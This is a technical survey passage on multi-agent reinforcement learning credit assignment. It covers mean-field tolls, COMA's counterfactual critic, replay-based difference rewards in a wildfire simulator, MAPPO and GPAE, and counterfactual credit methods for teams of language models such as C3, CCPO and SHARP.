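The pivot charge differs from the toll by at most $1.5/n$ minutes, or 0.00015 minutes for 10,000 robots. In the limit, it also no longer matters whether the other robots can re-optimise. Moving a few robots between the corridors at the optimum changes the total very little, so the others gain almost nothing by rearranging themselves after one robot leaves. This holds only for smooth costs and agents with little influence. The truck has much more influence, and 4,167 robots should change corridor if it leaves.

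### Equilibria, optima and tolls in large populations

The loss from not having such a toll has been studied in mean-field games, in which each member of a very large population minimises its own cost. Carmona, Graves and Tan (2018), in *Price of Anarchy for Mean Field Games*, define the price of anarchy as the social cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest cost a central planner could achieve, and note that equilibria are inefficient in general. In the corridors, selfish robots move to A until it also takes 2.5 minutes, which happens when five sixths of them use it. The average travel time is then 2.5 minutes instead of the optimal 1.98, so the price of anarchy is about 1.26. With a toll of 1.25 minutes on A, both corridors cost the same when 5/12 of the robots use A, so the optimum becomes an equilibrium.

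*From Nash Equilibrium to Social Optimum and vice versa* (2023) considers how to match the planner's optimal value and how unstable a social optimum is. Without the toll, the optimum in the corridors is quite unstable, because any robot on B could halve its travel time by switching to A.

For one class of mean-field games, *On Social Optima of Non-Cooperative Mean Field Games* (2016) shows that the equilibrium solves a convex social-welfare problem, which makes it easier to compute. Such a game may still need a toll, depending on what the welfare function measures. The selfish equilibrium in the corridors also solves a convex problem, but the function it minimises, $1.5M_A^2 + 2.5M_B$, is not the total travel time.

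### How precisely the toll can be estimated

Sampling works much better for the toll than for the difference between two totals. The toll is $3M_A$, so we only need to estimate $M_A$, the share of robots on A. Whether the population is 10,000 or ten million, a random sample of 100 robots gives this share with a standard error of about 0.05 and the toll with a standard error of about 0.15 minutes.

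An imperfect policy also causes only a limited error in the toll. The average travel time exceeds the optimum by $3(M_A - 5/12)^2$, so if the excess is 0.01 minutes, the share on A is off by at most 0.058, and the toll computed at that share is off by at most 0.17 minutes. When we subtracted totals, an error of the same size in the average could cause an error of 200 minutes in the marginal cost.

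These figures assume we know the formula for travel times. If a network has learned the mean-field cost from data, its predictions can be accurate while its derivative is wrong. Adding $0.01\sin(100M_A)$ to the true cost changes the predicted average by at most 0.01 minutes but changes the derivative by up to 1 minute, almost as much as the toll.

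## Do learned critics give each agent the right credit?

Computing the counterfactual advantages of eight agents with twenty actions each takes only 153 evaluations of $Q$, but 152 of them are for joint actions that the agents didn't take. Without a formula or a simulator, these values must come from a critic trained only on what happened. Such a critic can predict the team's return well and still get an agent's credit badly wrong, because credit is a small difference between large values.

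### COMA's critic

COMA, introduced in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues, 2017), is the standard method for learning this kind of credit. It is designed for agents that train together in a simulator or laboratory but later act on their own observations. Each agent has an actor, a network that turns its observations into action probabilities. One centralised critic, used only during training, estimates $Q$ from the full state and the joint action.

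COMA's critic takes the state, one agent's identity and the other agents' actions as input, and outputs a value for each of that agent's possible actions. One pass through the network therefore gives all the values needed to compute the agent's counterfactual advantage. With eight agents and twenty actions each, running the agents as one batch gives all 160 values at once, whereas a critic with a separate output for every joint action would need 25.6 billion outputs.

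The critic learns by comparing its prediction for the action taken with a target. The target adds up the actual rewards over the next several steps, then uses an older copy of the critic to estimate the rest. A parameter $\lambda$ sets how many steps of actual rewards the target includes on average. Foerster and colleagues used $\lambda = 0.8$, which gives an average of five steps. The critic gets no target for the nineteen actions the agent did not take, so it has to infer their values from other moments.

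### Why the baseline does not bias learning

The average that COMA subtracts from the value of the action taken is a baseline, a term that reduces noise without changing the expected update. As with the aristocrat utility, this works because an agent's action probabilities always sum to 1. The same proof covers any baseline $b(s,a_{-i})$ that does not depend on agent $i$'s own action. Since $\pi_i \nabla\log\pi_i = \nabla\pi_i$, its expected contribution to the policy gradient in state $s$ is, apart from a minus sign,

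$$\sum_{a_{-i}} \pi_{-i}(a_{-i}\mid s)\; b(s,a_{-i})\, \nabla\sum_{a_i} \pi_i(a_i\mid s) = 0.$$

The proof splits the joint probability into $\pi_{-i}$ and $\pi_i$, so it assumes that the agents choose independently given what they observe. It also shows why COMA avoids the self-consistency problem that Wolpert and Tumer found in the aristocrat utility. COMA's baseline changes with the policy, but its expected contribution to the update is always zero.

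Many other baselines qualify. Zhao and Xie (2025), in *Multi-level Advantage Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, note that one can average $Q$ over the actions of any group that includes agent $i$. In COMA, the group is agent $i$ alone. In MAPPO, a multi-agent version of PPO, it is the whole team, which makes the baseline $V(s)$ the same for everyone. Zhao and Xie combine these two baselines with a third, which averages over the agents whose behaviour is most closely related to agent $i$'s, as identified by an attention mechanism. The third is meant for cases such as three robots carrying a fridge together while a fourth does nothing. Their method beat earlier ones in StarCraft battles. By the proof, however, all these baselines lead to the same expected update if the estimate of $Q$ is the same, so a better baseline can make learning faster and steadier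 but can't correct errors in $Q$.

### Where bias still enters

COMA also uses the critic to estimate the value of the action the agent took, and the proof does not cover errors in that estimate. The robot from the earlier example chooses corridor A nine times out of ten, where A leads to a total of 6.5 minutes and B to 6. The expected update to its log-odds of choosing A is 0.09 times the difference between the values of A and B, or −0.045 with the correct values.

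Suppose one critic predicts totals that are ten minutes too high for both corridors. The errors cancel, so the update is still correct. A second critic is right about A but predicts 7 minutes for B, which is one minute too high. Its update is $0.09 \times (-6.5 + 7) = +0.045$, so the robot learns to choose A more often, although B's total is lower. Yet on data from this robot, the second critic has a root-mean-square error of only 0.32 minutes, compared with 10 minutes for the first, because the robot seldom takes B.

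*A Self-Evolving Default Action for Cooperative Tasks with Continuous Action Space* (2026) states that COMA's baseline measures an agent's contribution in a state accurately only if the agent has tried each of its actions there often enough. Foerster and colleagues prove that COMA converges to a locally optimal policy, but their conditions include a critic that is trained on complete returns and has a mathematical form matched to the policy. In their experiments they used an ordinary neural network and $\lambda = 0.8$, so the proof does not apply to those results.

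### The original StarCraft results

Foerster and colleagues tested COMA in small StarCraft battles. Each agent controlled one unit and could see only as far as that unit could shoot. The table shows the average percentage of battles won over 35 training runs. The column for separate critics shows the better of two versions.

| Team | Separate critics | Central critic for $V$ | Central critic, $Q - V$ | COMA |
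|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines | 56 | 83 | 83 | 87 |
| 5 marines | 63 | 67 | 71 | 81 |
| 5 wraiths | 57 | 65 | 76 | 82 |
| 2 dragoons, 3 zealots | 27 | 36 | 39 | 47 |

The comparison with $Q - V$ is the most informative, because that method also learns a central $Q$ but subtracts the same $V$ for every agent. COMA won 4 to 10 percentage points more often than $Q - V$. These were strong results in 2017, although a simple hand-written rule won 63% of the battles on the last map. No team had more than five agents. Foerster and colleagues reported that difficulty exploring limited larger teams more than the central critic did.

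### Learning the reward function instead

Castellini and colleagues argue against learning $Q$, because the critic's targets depend on its own changing estimates. Their algorithm, Dr.Reinforce, computes the aristocrat utility at every step from a known reward function and uses the discounted sum of these utilities in place of the return. If the reward function is unknown, a second version, Dr.ReinforceR, trains a network to predict the immediate reward. It then subtracts the network's average prediction over the agent's own actions from the reward the team received. The reward network has as many possible inputs as $Q$, but it trains on observed rewards, which do not shift as it learns.

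The experiments used two grid-world tasks with teams of increasing size. In the first, the agents had to spread out over a set of landmarks. With three agents, both COMA and Dr.ReinforceR learned good policies. In larger teams both fell short, but Dr.ReinforceR still did better than COMA. Dr.Reinforce, which uses the exact reward function, kept doing well. In the second task, predators had to stay close to a randomly moving prey. Dr.ReinforceR nearly matched Dr.Reinforce. With five or eight predators, COMA did worse than agents that learned independently without a critic.

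Castellini and colleagues also measured the networks' prediction errors. On the landmark task, COMA's critic had larger errors than the reward network, and its errors grew faster with the number of agents. On the predator task, the critic's errors became very small in larger teams even though the policies were poor, so low error did not indicate useful credit. Some of COMA's decline may be due to its learning rates, since Castellini and colleagues tuned all the methods' learning rates with three agents and kept them for larger teams.

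The proof that Dr.Reinforce leaves the expected update unchanged has a gap. It treats everything the method subtracts as independent of the agent's current action, which is true only for the current step. The terms subtracted at later steps depend on later states, which the current action influences. Suppose a robot parks in a doorway and this delays the team by 10 minutes at the next step, whatever the robot does at that step. The reward at that step is −10, and so is the average over the robot's possible actions. The difference is therefore zero, and the robot learns nothing about the harm it caused. With an accurate critic, COMA would penalise the parking. Dr.Reinforce avoids COMA's errors in $Q$ but can miss harm that comes later.

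### Checking credit by replaying a wildfire

The team's score is only indirect evidence of whether a critic's credit is right. Moghaddasi (2026), in *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark*, tested the credit directly in a simulator called FLARE. Fire spreads randomly over a 64-by-64 grid, and four hand crews, two bulldozers and two aircraft have up to 100 steps to contain it. Each of the eight agents chooses one of five moves and one of four suppression options, for a total of twenty possible actions. The agents can get in each other's way. For example, an aircraft can't drop water next to a ground crew. FLARE can restore any moment, including the state of its random number generator, and rerun the simulation from there with one action changed and the same random events.

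Moghaddasi trained agents with difference rewards, computed by replaying a single step in the simulator with and without one agent's suppression. The agent's reward was the burning that its suppression prevented, so an agent that only repeated a teammate's work earned nothing. Moghaddasi compared this signal with the shared reward, a simple reward for treating cells on or next to the fire, and the credit from a COMA-style critic. All four used MAPPO's learning procedure, with eight training runs each. The burn score, measured on thirty new fires, is each cell's burning time, capped and averaged over the map.

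| Training signal | Burn score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| COMA-style critic | 27.0% |
| Shared reward | 26.6% |
| Reward for working near the fire | 24.7% |
| Replayed difference reward | 20.9% |

Difference rewards beat each of the other signals in all eight pairs of runs with the same random seed. Their lead over the shared reward was 5.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 3.7 to 7.7. Moghaddasi then made the ground crews carry and refill their water and relaxed the rule about where they could start clearing strips of fuel. The lead grew to 9.9 points, with 11.3% for difference rewards and 21.2% for the shared reward (lower is better).

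In contrast, credit from the critic did no better than the shared reward. In four of the eight runs, the policy got stuck because its action scores moved outside a fixed limit, beyond which learning stops. Removing the limit did not help, and the burn score was then 27.3%. Training the critic on replayed one-step outcomes of actions that the agents had not taken brought the score to 26.9%, still worse than the shared reward in all eight pairs. Under a slightly earlier set of rules, none of twelve critic settings beat the shared reward either.

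### How far off the credit was

Moghaddasi graded the critics from the four runs whose policies had not got stuck. For each critic, the study chose eight moments and, from each one, tried each agent's twenty actions in turn, replaying each action sixteen times to the end of the fire, for a total of 20,480 replays per critic. Each replay kept the teammates' actions fixed at the first step, and every agent followed its trained policy after that.

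The critics predicted the team's return well, with an $R^2$ of 0.91 to 0.95, but the credit they assigned was 9 to 16 times too large. With 64 replays per action at earlier moments of the fires, the factor rose to between 20 and 42. Noise in the replays inflates the measured credit, so the smaller factors understate the critics' error. The critics also assigned credit when none of the agent's twenty actions changed the outcome in any replay, which happened in 19 to 47 of 64 cases, depending on the critic.

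The study's figures for one critic show how a critic can predict returns well and still get credit wrong. Its $R^2$ was 0.954 and its typical error in predicting the return was 0.0117, which implies that returns had a standard deviation of about 0.055. The typical credit in the replays was 0.00014, so an agent's choice of action accounted for less than a hundred-thousandth of the variance in returns. Credit nine times too large would lower $R^2$ by only about 0.0005, so training the critic to predict returns does almost nothing to correct such an error. For actions that never occur in the data, training does nothing to correct the credit if the critic is sufficiently flexible, because changing their predicted values changes the credit but not the training error.

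The critics also ranked the twenty actions almost identically for hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft, with a typical rank correlation of 0.98 to 0.99 between types. They received each agent's type as an input, but untrained critics of the same design produced rankings that were just as similar, so the critics had learned little about the differences from training. In a trial with three runs, giving the critics a separate output for each type and using the replayed training data reduced the correlation to between 0.14 and 0.30, but the burn score was still worse than with the shared reward.

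### What the replays leave open

A critic that overstates credit by a constant factor would do no harm in training, because MAPPO rescales the signals in each batch. Training depends on how the critic ranks an agent's actions, and the replays could not show whether that ranking was right. Even the 256 replays per action that Moghaddasi ran for one critic failed the study's own test of precision. The evidence that the credit was useless for training therefore comes from the burn score, not the replays. The size of the error does matter if the credit is to serve as a price.

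Sharing random events between runs works far better over one step than over a whole episode. In a one-step test under the earlier rules, using independent random events made the variance of the difference reward 934 times larger than sharing them did. About 47% of the estimates with independent events were negative, although suppression never increases burning in the simulator. Over a whole episode, the noise was still about as large as the credit even with shared events, probably because a different first action leads to different later events even when the random numbers are the same.

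The training signal is precise, but it counts only the burning prevented in the next step. A crew earns nothing when a strip it cleared stops the fire ten steps later. MAPPO adds up an agent's rewards over time, so a crew gets credit for walking towards a fire that it later suppresses, but not for making a teammate's later work more effective. Difference rewards over several steps might lower the burn score further, but Moghaddasi leaves this to future work.

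### Is credit for each agent necessary?

Many researchers train teams successfully with no individual credit at all. MAPPO gives every agent the same advantage, which measures how much better things went than the critic expected:

$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l\ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the advantage estimate is the actual return minus $V(s_t)$. Since $V(s_t)$ does not depend on any agent's current action, each agent's expected update is correct. The other agents' choices only add noise, which a team can average out if simulating experience takes little compute.

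*The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative, Multi-Agent Games* (2021) reports that PPO, with minimal tuning, was competitive on four benchmarks, including StarCraft battles and the card game Hanabi. *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2025) reports a wider comparison, in which MAPPO and the similar MAA2C were among the most consistent algorithms and COMA was among the worst overall.

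Part of COMA's weakness may come from its reliance on the critic rather than from individual credit as such. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Per-Agent Advantage Estimation for Multi-Agent Policy Optimization*, tested this with a method called GPAE. It learns COMA's baseline directly, as a function $B_i(s,a_{-i})$, and uses it in place of $V$ in MAPPO's formula:

$$\delta_t^i = r_t + \gamma B_i(s_{t+1},a_{-i,t+1}) - B_i(s_t,a_{-i,t}).$$

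With $\lambda = 1$, the later baselines cancel, leaving the actual return minus $B_i(s_t,a_{-i,t})$. An error in the learned baseline then adds noise but no bias, because the value of the action taken comes from real rewards. A smaller $\lambda$ reduces noise but introduces some bias.

MAPPO beat COMA on all twelve tasks, but GPAE beat MAPPO on all of them. The table gives the percentage of battles won on four of the StarCraft tasks.

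| Task | COMA | MAPPO | GPAE | GPAE reusing old data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 marines against 6 | 0.3 | 3.1 | 8.8 | 93.7 |
| 10 marines against 11 | 1.3 | 36.4 | 47.5 | 98.5 |
| 5 units, varied battles | 54.0 | 75.2 | 80.0 | 81.0 |
| 10 units, varied battles | 47.4 | 63.5 | 69.0 | 75.0 |

The fairest test of individual credit compares MAPPO with GPAE when GPAE doesn't reuse old data. In that test, GPAE scored 1 to 11 percentage points higher than MAPPO on the six StarCraft tasks. Most of GPAE's large improvement on the marine battles comes from reusing old data, which MAPPO did not do. Kim and colleagues also wrote their own version of COMA from the original description, so its very low scores may partly reflect their implementation.

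In another test, one of three agents occasionally stopped acting. COMA distinguished that agent's credit from its teammates' more clearly than a method based on summed difference rewards, but won fewer battles. Giving agents different credit is not enough if the credit is inaccurate. Kim and colleagues also object that summed difference rewards can change which policy looks best, as the doorway example shows for Dr.Reinforce.

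The objection to individual credit is therefore strong against COMA but much weaker when the credit is accurate. In FLARE, replacing the shared reward with difference rewards improved MAPPO itself. MAPPO with a shared reward is still a sensible first choice for a small team with plenty of simulated data, since it needs neither replays nor a critic for every joint action. But it only trains policies. Pricing an agent's harm or judging its responsibility requires a separate figure for each agent, which the shared advantage does not provide.

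### Counterfactuals from a critic for V

A critic for $V$ is easier to train than one for $Q$, since its inputs don't include the joint action. With a simulator that can branch, it can still give individual credit. Sinha, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2025), in *Transformer-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Networked Systems with Long-Range Interactions*, replace one agent's action, let the simulator produce the next state and apply the critic to it. If $r_b$ and $s'_b$ are the reward and next state when agent $i$ takes action $b$ and the others act as before, its credit is

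$$A_i = \big[r + \gamma V(s')\big] - \sum_b \pi_i(b\mid s)\,\big[r_b + \gamma V(s'_b)\big].$$

The simulator computes the immediate effects exactly, so the critic only has to estimate the values of the resulting states. An error in $V$ can still distort the credit if it differs between those states.

One of Sinha and colleagues' tasks is to contain an epidemic in a network of 50 agents, each of which can raise, lower or keep its level of protection. An agent's action directly changes only its own level, so the simulator can construct an alternative next state by changing one number. Each agent has two alternative actions, which makes 100 extra states per step. Sinha and colleagues count this as linear in the number of agents, but their count covers only constructing the states. The critic also has to evaluate them, and its attention mechanism compares every pair of agents in each state.

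This credit led to clearly better training than MAPPO's shared advantage, both for the epidemic and for a task in which agents spread a rumour. But the comparison changed the normalisation as well as the credit. At each step, Sinha and colleagues subtract the agents' average credit and divide by the standard deviation, while the shared advantage is normalised differently. The team average depends on each agent's own action, so the proof that baselines cause no bias no longer applies. For example, two robots may have to lift a heavy crate together, with each equally likely to lift or not. If both lift, their credits are equal, so subtracting the average leaves both with zero even though they succeeded.

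### Effects several steps ahead

A learned model of the environment can replace a simulator and predict an action's effects further ahead. *MAGIC* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to predict the next state from the current state and joint action. For each agent, it compares the predicted future after the agent's actual action with the futures after 64 alternative actions. It holds the other agents' first actions fixed, then lets all the agents respond to the predicted states. The agent's influence score is the average difference in its teammates' future states, such as their positions and health.

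This score measures how much an action affects the agent's teammates, not whether the effect is good. A robot that blocks a corridor would score highly. Yu and colleagues therefore multiply the score by a number between 0 and 1 that is larger when the whole team has just done better than expected, and add the result to the team's reward. The multiplier is the same for every agent, so the blocking robot can still get a bonus if its teammates do well for another reason. Yu and colleagues say that the multiplier does not estimate individual credit.

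The method worked well as an aid to training. Agents trained with it won an average of 86.0% of battles across six StarCraft tasks, compared with 73.3% for MAPPO. Another experiment, on three of those tasks, varied how many steps ahead the model predicted. MAPPO won 75.6% of battles on those three tasks.

| Steps ahead | Battles won | How well the model separates large effects from small ones |
|---|---|---|
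| 1 | 82.5% | 0.94 |
| 3 | 88.8% | 0.90 |
| 5 | 86.3% | 0.82 |
| 8 | 74.7% | 0.58 |
| 10 | 68.2% | 0.49 |

In the last column, 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is no better than chance. Looking three steps ahead captures delayed effects that one step misses, but the model's errors accumulate with each step. At ten steps, the model no longer separates the actions that matter from those that don't, and the agents do worse than with the shared reward alone.

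## How is an agent's contribution measured in teams of language models?

A learned critic has to predict what would have happened after a different action, and Moghaddasi's wildfire replays showed how wrong such predictions can be. In a team of language models, one can often try the other action and see what happens. A planner might outline a solution, then a solver works it out and a checker gives the final answer. Each agent reads the text that earlier ones wrote, so restoring a past moment can be as simple as cutting the conversation off at that point.

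In a team of language models, an action is a whole message, and an agent has too many possible messages to list. With only ten choices for each word, there would be $10^{100}$ possible 100-word messages. The average over an agent's own actions, which took twenty evaluations in the earlier examples, therefore has to be estimated from a sample. The problem is easier in other ways. Teams usually have only a few agents, and they mostly act in turn, so there is no need to average over what the others might choose at the same moment.

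Holding the other agents fixed also means something different when agents act in turn. If agent $i$'s message is replaced, the earlier messages stay the same, but the later agents read the new message and respond with their current policies. The comparison therefore gives a difference in $Q$, not a pivot charge.

### Replacing one message

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, propose a method called C3, short for credit assignment by counterfactual continuation. To credit a planner's message, C3 restores the prefix, which is everything written before that message. The planner writes $n$ alternative messages from this prefix. C3 inserts each alternative in turn and lets the rest of the team run to the end $c$ times, with every agent's policy frozen. The mean reward of these continuations, $\hat Q_j$, estimates the value of alternative $j$. Its credit is this value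 minus the average for the other alternatives:

$$\hat A_j = \hat Q_j - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{k \neq j} \hat Q_k.$$

Suppose four plans have four continuations each, and the team solves the problem 4, 2, 2 and 0 times. The mean rewards are 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The best plan gets a credit of $1 - 1/3 = 2/3$, the two middle plans get 0, and the worst gets $-2/3$.

The other plans come from the same policy and the same prefix, so their average is an unbiased estimate of how well the planner does on average from that prefix. The credit is therefore an unbiased estimate of the counterfactual advantage, and computing it uses no learned model.

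### When is a rerun exact?

A rerun is exact if the recorded prefix determines the probabilities of everything that follows as fully as the complete state of the system would. Each continuation is still a random draw, so the credit contains sampling noise even then. Chen and colleagues distinguish three cases:

- **Recorded.** The record contains everything that affects later messages, including tool results, stored memories and decisions about which agent goes next, and a reset restores all of it.
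- **Resampled.** Some component is random, and each rerun draws it afresh from the right distribution. The credit stays unbiased but becomes noisier.
- **Hidden state.** Something outside the record affects what follows, so C3 offers no guarantee. If an agent has already changed a live database, for example, cutting off the conversation doesn't undo the change.

Chen and colleagues assume that a system has hidden state unless someone can show that it belongs to one of the other two cases.

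Even a complete record may not return a model to exactly the same internal state. *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (Matteson, 2026) compared resuming a model mid-output from its saved internal state with giving it the text so far as a new prompt. It estimated the credit for single tokens, the word pieces that a model generates, at points where the model was nearly undecided, using one sample per estimate. Two runs from the same saved state disagreed on 9% to 23% of the estimates, and giving the model the text changed the estimates 14 to 28 percentage points more often than that. Chen and colleagues describe the disturbance as close to zero on average, so it should matter less for whole messages with several continuations each.

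### The noise stays the same but the signal can shrink

If the reward varies with variance $\sigma^2$ between continuations of the same message, the mean for one alternative has variance $\sigma^2/c$. The average for the other alternatives uses $(n-1)c$ continuations, so the variance of the credit, for a given set of alternatives, is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{c} + \frac{\sigma^2}{(n-1)c} = \frac{\sigma^2 n^2}{B_u (n-1)},$$

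where $B_u = nc$ is the number of continuations spent at that decision point. The number of agents does not appear in this formula. With four alternatives and four continuations each, the variance is $\sigma^2/3$. For a reward of 0 or 1, $\sigma^2$ is at most 1/4, so the standard error is at most 0.29. In tests on six workflows with 2 to 10 messages per run, the observed variance was between 0.90 and 1.07 times the predicted one.

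The number of agents still matters if the total budget is fixed. With 160 continuations, a two-agent chain can use 80 for each message, but a ten-agent chain can use only 16, which makes the variance of each credit five times as large. With a budget of eight alternatives and five or more messages to credit, some messages would have no alternative to compare with.

Low noise also doesn't help if the alternatives hardly differ in value. Chen and colleagues split the continuations of each message into two halves and checked whether the alternatives ranked in the same order in both. The table shows the results for the opening message of each workflow, with four alternatives and four continuations of each. A reliability of 1 means the two rankings always match, and 0 means they are unrelated.

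| Workflow | Messages per run | Variance of true values | Noise variance of the mean | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-agent chain | 2 | 0.077 | 0.023 | 0.64 |
| Two agents, two turns each | 4 | 0.031 | 0.016 | 0.46 |
| Planner, two parallel solvers, integrator | 4 | 0.025 | 0.033 | 0.28 |
| Three-agent chain | 3 | 0.014 | 0.038 | 0.16 |
| Five-agent chain | 5 | 0.011 | 0.041 | 0.15 |
| Ten-agent chain | 10 | 0.003 | 0.049 | 0.01 |

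The noise variance doubles from the two-agent chain to the ten-agent chain, while the variance of the true values falls by a factor of about 25. The opening agent in the ten-agent chain just restates the problem, and the nine other agents can make up for a poor restatement. Matching the reliability of the two-agent chain would take roughly fifty times as many continuations. Measuring one small effect in a large team's noisy return is difficult for the same reason. The figures cover only opening messages, so later messages in the same chain may be easier to rank.

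C3 draws its continuations independently. Sharing random draws between runs could reduce the noise. *Same Luck, Different Choice* (2026) shares them for single language-model agents whose tools always return the same output for the same input.

### How C3 compares with a critic

For the two-agent chain, Chen and colleagues compared C3's rankings with a reference made from 16 fresh continuations per alternative. With four continuations of its own, C3 reached a rank correlation of 0.69. A second set of 16 continuations reached only 0.73, so C3 was close to the best score possible against this reference. A critic trained on C3's data reached 0.29, and it still scored below C3 with two to four times as much data. The critic was a small network that first trained on only 400 decision points, so a larger one might do better. Once trained, a critic needs no continuations.

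Chen and colleagues then used C3 to train two copies of a small language model, one to write a plan and the other to solve the problem. They compared it with MAPPO and with MAGRPO, which gives every message in a run the same score, based on how that run compares with others on the same problem. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, C3 scored 82.8%, MAGRPO 74.5% and MAPPO 69.3%. C3's lead over MAGRPO was 8.28 points (95% interval 7.5 to 9.1). On three other benchmarks, C3 and MAGRPO did not differ significantly.

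This test limited each message to 512 tokens. In another, with a limit of 2,048, the model scored 88.5% on MATH500 before training with C3 and only 89.5% after. Much of the large gain under the shorter limit may therefore come from the model learning to finish its messages within 512 tokens.

Under the longer limit, C3 used 37% fewer training tokens than MAPPO. For each problem, C3 generated two plans and four solutions for each plan, or 10 messages. MAPPO generated eight separate plans with one solution each, or 16 messages. The four solutions for a plan also serve as alternatives to one another, so C3 can use the same runs to assign credit to both agents.

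### The cost of a long chain

This saving does not carry over to long chains. In a chain of ten agents, C3 has to rerun nine agents to credit the first, eight to credit the second, and so on down to none for the last. One continuation from every decision point therefore takes $9 + 8 + \dots + 0 = 45$ messages. With four alternatives per agent and four continuations per alternative, C3 generates $16 \times 45 = 720$ downstream messages plus the 40 alternatives, compared with 10 messages in the original run.

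For a chain of $K$ agents, the number of downstream messages is

$$nc\,\frac{K(K-1)}{2},$$

which grows with the square of the chain's length. Twenty agents need 3,040 messages. This is far less than exponential growth, but it assumes that 16 continuations per decision point are enough. For the opening agent of the ten-agent chain, they take 144 messages and produce a ranking that is barely better than chance. Fifty times as many continuations would take about 7,200 messages for that agent alone.

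Branching again at every agent, as in the two-agent training runs, would scale worse to long chains. With only two alternatives per agent, a ten-agent tree has $2 + 4 + \dots + 2^{10} = 2{,}046$ messages, and each further agent roughly doubles the total.

### Removing an agent instead

Removing an agent and rerunning the team takes fewer runs than sampling alternative messages. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach in a method called CCPO, for a thinker that writes down its reasoning and a solver that reads it and answers. The solver also answers the same question without the thinker's message, and the thinker's credit is the pair's reward minus the solver's reward alone. Removing the solver would leave no answer to reward, so the solver learns from a mixture of the two rewards.

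Li and colleagues argue that a shared reward encourages free-riding. If the solver would have been right without the thinker, the shared reward still reinforces whatever the thinker wrote, whereas CCPO gives the thinker zero credit. Subtracting the reward for the solver's independent answer leaves the thinker's expected update unchanged because that answer does not depend on the thinker's current message. The proof is the same as for COMA's baseline. CCPO does not require evaluating coalitions, although Li and colleagues acknowledge that a single removal can misrepresent an agent's contribution when agents interact strongly.

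The results were mixed. With one training algorithm, CCPO beat the shared reward on MATH500 for all four models tested, by 1.0 to 2.2 points. On AMC23, a set of competition problems, CCPO scored 10 points higher than the shared reward with one model and 12.5 points lower with another. Each figure comes from a single training run, and CCPO also used more computation, so small differences are weak evidence of which method is better.

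Chen and colleagues object that removing an agent measures the value of its presence, not of its message. In the normal team the planner always writes something, so a solver that receives no plan is in a situation that never occurs there. More runs don't remove this difference. The difference shifts the credit of every message at a given decision point by the same amount, so it doesn't change how those messages rank. But the shift varies between decision points, which distorts comparisons between agents.

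Suppose a thinker writes good and ordinary plans equally often, and the solver succeeds 90% of the time with a good plan, 70% with an ordinary one and 60% with none.

| Plan | Credit compared with the thinker's average | Credit compared with no plan |
|---|---|---|
| Good | +0.1 | +0.3 |
| Ordinary | −0.1 | +0.1 |

Both columns show that a good plan is worth 0.2 more than an ordinary one, so the expected training update is the same. The first column usually gives less noisy updates, but its average is always zero, so it can't show whether the thinker is worth having. The second column shows that the thinker raises the success rate by 20 points on average. Chen and colleagues' objection is therefore right about the value of a message, but removal is the correct comparison for deciding whether to keep the agent. Li and colleagues left the thinker out of three trained teams and found that accuracy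 on MATH500 fell by 1.4 to 4.6 points.

One can also measure the effect of removing a single message. *Wrong but Useful* (2026) does this for solvers that send messages to an integrator, which combines them into one answer. Some messages with a wrong answer still made the integrator more likely to be right, as might happen when a message contains a useful equation but also an arithmetic error. Marking each message right or wrong therefore does not measure its contribution.

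### A Shapley value with one term

SHARP, from *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026), trains a planner that hands out subtasks to workers with tools such as web search. The paper presents the method as based on Shapley values and gives the full formula. It then calculates a worker's credit as

$$\text{credit}_m = R(\tau) - R(\tau^{\setminus m}),$$

where $R(\tau)$ is 1 if the team's final answer is correct and 0 if not, and $\tau^{\setminus m}$ is the run with worker $m$'s contribution masked. This is a single leave-one-out difference, the Shapley term in which the worker joins last. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey, describes SHARP as sampling coalitions, but this formula contains none.

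The shortcut brings back the problem of the two robots and the crate. Two workers get no credit if they find the same fact, and each gets full credit if they find two different facts that are both necessary. After training with SHARP, about 13% of the calls to workers had positive credit and 4% had negative. The paper takes the remaining 83% as a sign that many calls may be redundant or neutral, but some of these workers may have found something essential that another worker also found.

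The planner's credit is proportional to the average of its workers' credits, with negative credits counted as zero. This term can therefore reward the planner for assigning a useful subtask but cannot penalise it for assigning a harmful one.

The credit also depends on how answers are graded. In one of the paper's examples, a worker was asked which party held the governorship of Virginia in 1781 and correctly reported that formal parties did not yet exist. When the worker was masked, the planner answered "Democratic-Republican". The paper classes this worker as harmful, so the grader must have accepted the anachronistic answer.

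Using the credit as a training signal raised accuracy on MuSiQue, a set of questions that take several steps to answer, from 47.0% to 50.8%. It also roughly doubled the time per training batch, from 684 to 1,345 seconds, but the trained team used about 9% fewer tokens per question.

The full Shapley value can be computed for very small teams. *Market Regime Council for Dynamic Credit Assignment in Multi-Agent LLM Decision Systems* (2026) has every coalition produce its own investment decision and calculates Shapley values from how these decisions perform, which is feasible because four agents form only 15 non-empty coalitions.

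### Predicting the reward of the reruns

C3 has to score the outcome of every rerun. Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *COSAC*, avoid this with a simple model of the reward, which they fit to the team's ordinary runs. For agents that act in a fixed order, the model is a sum with one term per agent, $\sum_k \varphi_k(a_k)$. Agent $k$'s credit is then

$$\varphi_k(a_k) - \mathbb{E}\big[\varphi_k \mid a_{<k}\big] + \sum_{j>k}\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\varphi_j \mid a_{\le k}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\varphi_j \mid a_{<k}\big]\Big),$$

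where $a_{<k}$ stands for the actions before agent $k$'s, and $a_{\le k}$ includes its own. The first two terms compare the agent's action with its average action, as in the aristocrat utility. The sum adds the effect on later agents, for instance when a clear plan leads the solver to write better code. To estimate these averages, COSAC lets the agents generate new continuations but uses the model to predict their rewards.

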